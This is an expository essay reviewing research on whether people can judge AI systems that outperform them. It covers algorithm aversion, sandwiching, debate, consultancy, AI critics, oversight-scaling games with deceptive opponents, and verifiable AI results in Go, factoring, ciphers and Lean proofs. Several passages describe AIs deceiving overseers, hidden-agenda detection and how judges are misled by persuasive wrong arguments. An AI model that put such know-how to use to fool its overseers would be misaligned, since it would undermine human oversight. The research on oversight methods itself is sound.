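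Seeing a machine make a mistake changes how much people rely on it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants first went through 15 forecasts, seeing their own, a statistical model's, or both, and learned the true result after each one. Others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students.

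The model forecast more accurately than the participants in the practice round, missing by 23 points on average compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. Across five studies, the 741 people who saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although it was more accurate for 83% of them.

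Pride can't fully explain this effect, because it also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant. It also appeared when the model was much more accurate than the participants. In another task, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. The effect was smaller in that task, at least among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. In this group, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

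Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. Participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right when people got about two. But seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's forecasts lowered confidence in that person in only one.

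Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds (the truth was 164) and could then revise their guess. Someone who went from 183 to 173 had moved halfway towards the advice. On average, people moved 45% of the way if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, but 30% if they thought the same number came from other people. Similar differences appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and who would find whom attractive.

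The two sets of experiments are compatible because their designs differ. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and most of the experiments compared it with other people rather than with the participant. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past forecasts, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another person, but only 66% chose it over themselves. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, too, people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and then lose it too easily.

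Even people who favored the algorithm relied on it too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

Experts used advice even less. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than laypeople's. The accuracy result may not hold in general, because it depends on only three events and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. But it raises the possibility that experts will keep trusting their own judgment after an AI's has become better.

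Giving people some control may make them more willing to defer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If they can move a forecast by only a few points, they also can't make it much worse.

In all of these feedback experiments, participants learned the true result after each forecast. People who use a chatbot usually don't find out whether its answer was right, so they lose confidence in it mainly when they notice a mistake themselves.

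### Mistakes that anyone can see

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, is about mistakes of this kind. The researchers looked for questions that people could solve without special knowledge, that at least one leading model had failed, and on which a model's failure would seem absurd given its other abilities. They call this last requirement "Shock Value". One of the 544 questions shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

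The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Four people tried each of 136 original questions without a calculator or other aids, and 91% of their answers were right. The researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. The best models therefore made fewer mistakes than individual people did, on questions chosen because earlier models had failed them and most people had solved them.

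The errors that remain are a poor guide to a model's overall ability because people and models find different things hard. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models' hardest tasks included counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest for people.

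A layperson notices an AI's mistakes most easily in tasks that people do well, and these tend to be the tasks that models do worst. AI systems that still miscount objects in pictures have solved famous open problems in mathematics, whereas a person who couldn't count seven mugs would probably be bad at advanced mathematics. Laypeople may therefore underrate an AI at mathematics. They may also overrate it at medicine, because they miss many errors in specialized work, as they did with GPT-3's medical answers.

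Online sharing makes the errors people see even less representative. A model that is right 98% of the time will make 20,000 mistakes on a million questions, and people are likely to pass on the most ridiculous ones. Kelly and colleagues used widely shared posts about such failures as the starting point for their own search for questions.

A mistake may not even predict how the model will do on the next question of the same kind. Each original question in the test has three close variants, which might change the names or the layout, for example. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a set of four questions, it usually failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly all six times. This was true of 61% to 85% of such sets, depending on the model.

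Occasional mistakes still matter to someone who relies on a model repeatedly. When the researchers required a model to answer all four questions in a set correctly on each of four tries, the top five models' average score fell to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind on this stricter measure.

A visible mistake is also good evidence about work that depends on the same skill. An analyst who sees a model misread a chart should check the figures in any report the model bases on charts. But the mistake is only weak evidence of whether the model would draw sound conclusions from the right figures.

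A model's mistake in counting coffee mugs may not be good evidence of how well it does other visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, GPT-6 Astra did better than people in every category of the "Real" set. It scored 94% to people's 87% on questions such as which object is closer, and 86% to their 71% on questions such as whether an object is within a certain distance. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People also did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. Still, someone who trusted her own eyes after seeing a model miscount mugs would probably have done worse on the "Real" questions than if she had deferred to GPT-6 Astra.

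## Tests of methods that help weaker judges

A judge who always defers to an AI matches the AI's accuracy with no effort. A method for helping weaker judges should beat that accuracy, or at least help them catch some of the AI's errors. Many experiments compare assisted judges only with unassisted ones, which is a much easier test to pass.

### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model with more knowledge than they have, and experts check the result. In one of Ajeya Cotra's examples, medical advice, a language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a lot of outdated research and bad advice from social media. People without medical training might ask it each question in several ways and keep only the answers that stay the same. If doctors then find the advice poor, the researchers change the method and try again,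 until they have one that works on the first attempt.

Bowman and colleagues ran the simpler version in 2022, using known answers in place of the experts. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which were too long for participants to finish within the five-minute limit.

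| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who used the model scored about ten points higher than they would have by simply accepting its answers. On the story questions, they asked the model for quotations and looked for them in the text. On the exam questions, some asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake couldn't carry over into the model's later answers.

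Only four people did each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had done better alone than the model, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers wouldn't. They were still overconfident. When the group's vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

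Recchia and colleagues later suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In the original conversations, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong, and the gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, participants might have sent more messages when they ended up right. But harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model was useless.

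The suggested strategy could easily have produced a gain of this size. With four options, a person who scores 57% alone could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. Suppose she defers instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, its score when asked directly. Her accuracy is then

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

which is what people with the model scored. This assumes that she knows exactly which answers she knows, and that the model does as well on the questions she can't answer as on the others. Real people would do somewhat worse, so a little skill in questioning the model may have made up the difference. For the story questions, the same calculation gives about 72%, five points below the actual result, and there Recchia and colleagues found no link between long conversations and wrong answers. Being able to check a quotation against the text probably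 did help.

The strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because there will be fewer questions that a person can answer and the model can't.

### Arguments for both answers, and online research

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few laypeople could answer, to see whether people could do more than fill gaps in a model's knowledge. The questions covered medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, talked to a GPT model and then answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both options.

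Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, reliably below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result is plausible because someone who hears only the case for a wrong answer may never think of a reason to doubt it.

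Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to separate questions. Contradictions are a useful warning sign when a model is inconsistent, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval made the model's arguments more consistent without making them more accurate.

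The second study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with around 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and the answers were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to check its answer. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, for example, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of each candidate verb.

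People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. Those with the list did slightly worse in the first wave of the study, but the difference disappeared in the second, when the researchers offered $15 for each right answer. After roughly 1,700 hours of research, neither group had done better than they would have by simply deferring. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help, so a better list might have worked.

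Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them, at 90% and 88%, scored higher than anyone in the main study of 106 people did. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowers scores, but these two results suggest that a layperson could find most of the answers online.

Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can also contain many true statements. Someone checking analysis A of the supply contract would find that clause 14 exists and that the analysis describes it correctly. Each detail she confirmed would make the conclusion look more reliable, although the mistake lies in a clause the analysis never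 mentions.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a method that did better than always deferring to the AI. They asked people only about cases in which the AI was unsure, and got the best results by showing them what the AI had found but not what it had concluded.

Laypeople and an AI fact-checker each judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual laypeople. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of laypeople. Using the votes for those sentences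 and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved on no help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this raised individual raters' accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed (62% without help and 64% with it). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The whole system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence.

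Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain looks slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. The quotations also stopped helping as raters gained experience. By a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75% to 83%. Sending uncertain sentences to people still scored 90.3%, better than the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this approach on a much wider range of questions, from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behavior by AI systems. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of laypeople 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division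 would have reached only 78%.

The fact-checkers did better than the AI on questions where it was unsure, but these laypeople did worse. On a set of questions where the AI had low confidence, the laypeople scored 28% and GPT-5-mini scored 38%. Showing them the model's two most likely answers brought them level with it, mainly because they adopted more of its correct answers. They also improved on questions the model got wrong, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

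People and the AI were about equally good at one of the deception tasks, spotting an AI with a hidden agenda (83% and 82%). Combining their judgments might have helped, but the AI's confidence didn't indicate when it was wrong about deception. Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and give people the parts it was unsure about. For conversations with a possibly deceptive AI, the smaller questions were about the topic of conversation, such as gardening advice, and never about whether that AI was behaving suspiciously. People can miss whatever an AI leaves out when it chooses what they check, and their accuracy on these tasks didn't improve at all.

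### Debate and consultancy

In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer to a judge, while in debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. An AI defending analysis A would have to explain away clause 22 once its opponent had quoted it, and the rater could read the clause for herself.

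The early tests used questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer them. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had debaters who had read a story argue in front of judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer that may be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024. After these debates, human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

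In the last two studies, the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see, so the quotations may account for much of the benefit. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested weak AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, where the judges saw the same material as the debaters. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judges answer directly.

Most of these studies assigned the consultant a side at random, so it was right half the time and a judge who always deferred to it would have scored 50%. An AI in ordinary use gives its best answer. In open consultancy, the AI likewise chooses which side to argue, so a judge who always defers is as accurate as the AI, and that can be much harder to beat than 50%.

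In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued the cases using reference sources, and judges could ask questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, about half of the judges who had started out right changed their minds.

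In the published counts, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. Suppose instead that the AI chose its own side and was right 90% of the time. If judges reacted to its arguments as they did in the experiment, and debate stayed 70% accurate whichever side the AI favored, the results for 100 claims would be as follows.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
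|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's answer | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Open consultancy | 6 | 14 | 79% |
| Debate | 3 | 27 | 70% |

Debate would have the lowest accuracy but would stop most of the wrong answers. As with overriding an AI, the best method depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false alarm. With these figures, simply deferring to the AI is most accurate whenever it is right more than about 70% of the time. Claims that the AI gets wrong may also be harder than average to debate correctly, in which case debate would let more than three errors through. Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off when the AI could choose its side, as debate helped their AI judges when the AI was wrong and hurt them when the AI was right.

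Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments involved 507 people in total and used little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and no text was hidden from the judges. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it near 50%.

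The improvement was statistically significant, but the final score was only slightly above chance. The percentages imply 92 judges, so the true figure could be between about 47% and 68%. The evidence is firmer when the researchers include other participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In this larger pool, 61% were right after the debate, as were 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help, but combining individual judgments did. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy went from 46% to 65%.

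All of these scores are far below what laypeople would probably have achieved by deferring to an AI. Five AI models that Carro and colleagues used as weaker judges answered 85–93% of the same questions correctly before seeing any debate. A layperson who asked one of these models would almost certainly have done better than one who read Opus 4.5 debating itself. Debate might still be useful if the judge had reason to think that the AI would lie about its answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

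The AI judges gained little. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Models that can already answer correctly have little to gain from an argument, which may persuade them to change their answer.

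In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, a one-round debate made no difference to human raters, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. Raters may have ignored the two conflicting arguments because they had no quick way to tell which was right.

### AI critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics, which are AIs that look for errors in another AI's answer, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model solved each problem and argued for its solution, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its view. A weaker model, acting as judge, then decided whether the solution was right. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the solver.

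The main measure (macro-F1) gives equal weight to how well judges identify right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. Critics raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, judges approved seven to ten fewer of every 100 wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as without critics. Judges who simply deferred would have approved all of the wrong solutions, which made up roughly 26–40% of the total.

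The critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what they said. A useful critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, which the judge can trace through the code. In the two unsuccessful pairs, adding a critic made judges check far less often, and they summarized its objection instead of verifying it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these conditions or the models' general ability explain the results. But their results suggest that a critic could easily be screened before use by testing whether it outperforms the judge on problems with known answers. Further rounds of argument didn't help more than a single critique.

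Critics also report errors that don't exist. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model for finding bugs in code, did better than individual human reviewers but sometimes invented problems. According to Jain and colleagues, a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. When most answers are right, a critic's false alarms can outnumber the real errors it finds, as they can with human reviewers. A judge who can't tell false alarms from real errors will end up deferring to the critic instead of the original AI.

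Replacing the human judge with another AI doesn't remove the problem if the two AIs make the same mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

Adding AI judges helps little when all are copies of one model. Carro and colleagues gave some judges in each panel a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them discuss the answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 17% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 9% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so using different models may not fully explain the improvement. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no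 reliable difference in either kind of panel.

### How oversight changes as the ability gap grows

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight would work as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grew. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer faced an opponent trying to deceive or defeat it: debate, the party game Mafia, finding a hidden flaw in code, and a contest over whether to trust an AI adviser in a war game. They used the results to estimate the chance of success if people supervised a system through a chain of increasingly capable AI overseers.

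The estimated chance of successful oversight was about 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for the code game and 9% for the war game when the gap between the first overseer and the final system was 400 Elo points. The chance fell further in all four games as the gap grew. These figures come from curves fitted to simplified games, so they are a poor forecast for any real system, but they suggest that the choice of method can matter a great deal at the same gap in ability.

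These results may overstate how well debate works. Recchia and colleagues point out that the debate questions stayed equally hard throughout. In practice, people will want to use more capable systems on harder problems. Stronger judges won more often, but they may have known more of the answers, in which case their wins are weak evidence that they could assess arguments on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

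### Specialists who rule answers out

An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. For each question, the evaluators pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, they have the right answer. If the specialist says no, they have ruled out one option, and they can record whether the AI chose it. A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option, but a wrong one often avoids it too, by luck. If q is the share of these cases in which the AI avoids the ruled-out option,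 its accuracy is

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so evaluators need more of them. To match the precision of n right answers, they need

$$n\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

For an AI that is 70% accurate, the method needs about 3.9 times as many "no" judgments as it would right answers when there are four options, and 12.4 times as many when there are ten. It may still be worthwhile if nobody can supply the right answers.

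The method estimates how often the AI is right, and therefore how well people would do by always deferring to it. It doesn't show a doctor whether to accept a particular diagnosis. It also works only for questions with a complete list of options that divide cleanly into separate specialties. The supply contract, with its interacting clauses, doesn't meet these conditions.

The specialists' mistakes can distort the estimate. With four options, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by three points, and with ten options by nine. The specialists also have to be right within their own fields, because if an AI recognizes an unusual form of heart disease that the cardiologist wrongly rules out, the method counts the correct diagnosis as an error.

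## Games, proofs and ciphers: cases in which AI is ahead of its human judges

The result of a board game doesn't depend on expert opinion, so people can recognize that a program's unusual move was correct when the program wins. Factoring, codebreaking and mathematics have similar tests. AI systems now do some of this work better than the best people, so these fields can show when people are able to recognize a better result without understanding why it is better.

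### Match results and single moves

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, recall that its 37th move in one game completely surprised Lee and the commentators. Some commentators thought at first that it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and professionals came to admire the move.

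In the fourth game, AlphaGo again played moves that baffled the commentators, but this time they were mistakes, and Lee won. Experts who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong to trust these. People who had never played Go could still follow the score.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1, which is weaker evidence that it was the better player than it sounds, because either of two equally strong players has a 6 in 32 chance (19%) of winning at least four games out of five. The evidence became conclusive the following winter, when an updated version won 60 straight online games against top professionals. The chance of doing that against equally strong opponents is less than one in a quintillion.

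Even 60 wins don't show which moves were good, since a player can make several bad moves and still win. A winning record can also hide weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't exploit. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) cites research in which simple strategies designed to beat one particular Go program defeated programs that play far better than people.

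### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Once people know that a program is stronger, they can try to learn why. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if learning it improved a second AI system's play. They turned these patterns into chess puzzles.

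In one chess puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row and regroups its pieces on the left, while most players would capture on the right, where the fight seems to be. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps its advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried more puzzles. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. If each player's score had been as likely to fall as to rise, all four would have improved one time in 16. But the researchers compared the players' scores only with their own earlier scores, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

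A player could also learn to predict AlphaZero's moves without understanding them. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they did understand the plans, but the researchers had chosen those ideas for being teachable. The study shows that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much. It also gives no reason to expect that a club player could understand it.

### Factors that anyone can multiply

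Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If they divide by each prime number in turn, they will succeed on the 23rd try, with 83. Anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difference. Its security depends on nobody being able to factor a very large public number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number, which Weis found with Anthropic's Claude on September 19, 2026. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 years of chip time, equivalent to 1,100 chips running the whole time.

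A computer can check the answer in well under a second. A person can make a partial check by hand: the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product, 449,391, ends in the same three digits as the challenge number. Nobody needs to trust Weis or Claude, or know anything about factoring methods, to check the answer. When another researcher factored a slightly smaller number earlier that month, people were still asking how he had done it after his post went viral. Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* looked into whether he had really used only pencil and paper.

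A layperson can check the factors of the 896-bit number that AI helped to factor by multiplying them, but needs a specialist to explain whether the result puts anyone's data in danger. Most RSA keys in use have 2,048 bits. The standard formula for the running time of the best known classical method implies that factoring a number of that size takes tens of billions of times as much work. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also concludes that ordinary computers can't yet factor a 2,048-bit number. Someone who knows only about the 896-bit result might think that these keys are nearly within reach.

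### Ciphers and readable text

In the fall of 2026, people with little training in codebreaking used AI to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours to decode two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, which gave the positions of French and allied troops. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

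Readable text is strong evidence that a solution is right, because a wrong key almost always produces gibberish. In the simplest kind of cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which gives 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys. The mathematician Claude Shannon's work on English implies that a random string of n letters has a chance of roughly 2^(−3.2n) of making sense. The expected number of wrong keys that produce readable text is therefore about

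$$26! \times 2^{-3.2n}$$

For a message of 28 letters, that is around one half, so a readable solution could easily be wrong. For 100 letters, it is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

This reasoning holds only if the text comes from applying one fixed key to the whole message. A language model can write a convincing letter from 1809 whether or not it has solved the cipher, so a judge who only reads the letter can judge only its fluency. To check the solution, she has to apply the key herself, or have a computer do it, and see whether the same text comes out.

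Even then, some details may be uncertain. Military ciphers often had separate symbols for names and places. If a symbol appears only once, several towns might fit the sentence, and a historian would have to compare the letter with other records of where the troops were. Church asked Tomokiyo to verify his solution. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. If a message is very short, even a correct solution might be impossible to confirm.

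### What a proof checker verifies

Checking a mathematical proof used to require an expert, but Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do much of that work. Someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean. A small program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the permitted axioms (basic assumptions) and results already proved, so a convincing style doesn't affect the result.

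Computers can check proofs that are far too long for people to check. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it.

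People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim they care about. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean but forgets to exclude zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line disproof even though Fermat's theorem is true. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject. A layperson can run Lean without being able to tell whether the statement defines a four-dimensional sphere correctly.

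A checked proof may also cover less than the papers published with it. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture implies that any space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere also matches it under a stricter test of smoothness. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof checked in Lean shows that a counterexample exists. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many. The Lean proof takes a different route from the main paper, so it confirms the paper's central conclusion but not its argument.

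### Correct proofs that experts hadn't understood

The Unique Games Conjecture is, roughly, that a problem with many simultaneous constraints can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, along with hundreds of other results. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs.

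He quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that no one could read it without an AI's help. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining how it avoided known obstacles. She could tell that the main construction was new and called it "some alien craziness".

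The proof was correct, but the paper was so poorly written that a reviewer without the Lean certificate would have had good reasons to reject it. In most of the experiments with laypeople, judges made the opposite error and overrated bad work because it was polished. The certificate let experts accept the theorem first and then try to understand it, much as AlphaZero's record gave the grandmasters a reason to study its odd moves.

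That works only for results with a formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Mathematicians have to judge those by reading the papers or relying on other evidence.

A result in optimization shows that an expert can judge a theorem's importance without having read its proof. Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a set of shops. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, moves along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes a public online collaboration that Kalai once organized to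 settle the question. It didn't succeed, but in November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof produced by AI.

Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she hadn't looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. She also explains why the result matters little in practice. She cites an AI's figure of 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions for the smallest shape in the proof. More importantly, real versions of the simplex method don't only move from corner to corner but also use tricks such as slightly changing the constraints. Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that one version using this trick is always reasonably fast.

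The Lean file contains none of this. Huiberts could explain what the theorem meant in practice because she knows how the software works. A layperson with the same certificate might have concluded that delivery companies needed new algorithms. Understanding also matters for its own sake. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

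### Papers their authors may not understand

If AI can produce correct proofs that experts can't follow, people can also submit papers they don't understand. This is partly why the organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote new rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors no longer need to understand a problem, or why anyone cares about it, to write a paper that solves it. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

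STOC's rules allow AI but require authors to disclose any substantial use of it. Each author can submit at most five papers, all submissions are public, and reviewers can see the authors' names. The organizers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The public list has 1,665 submissions.

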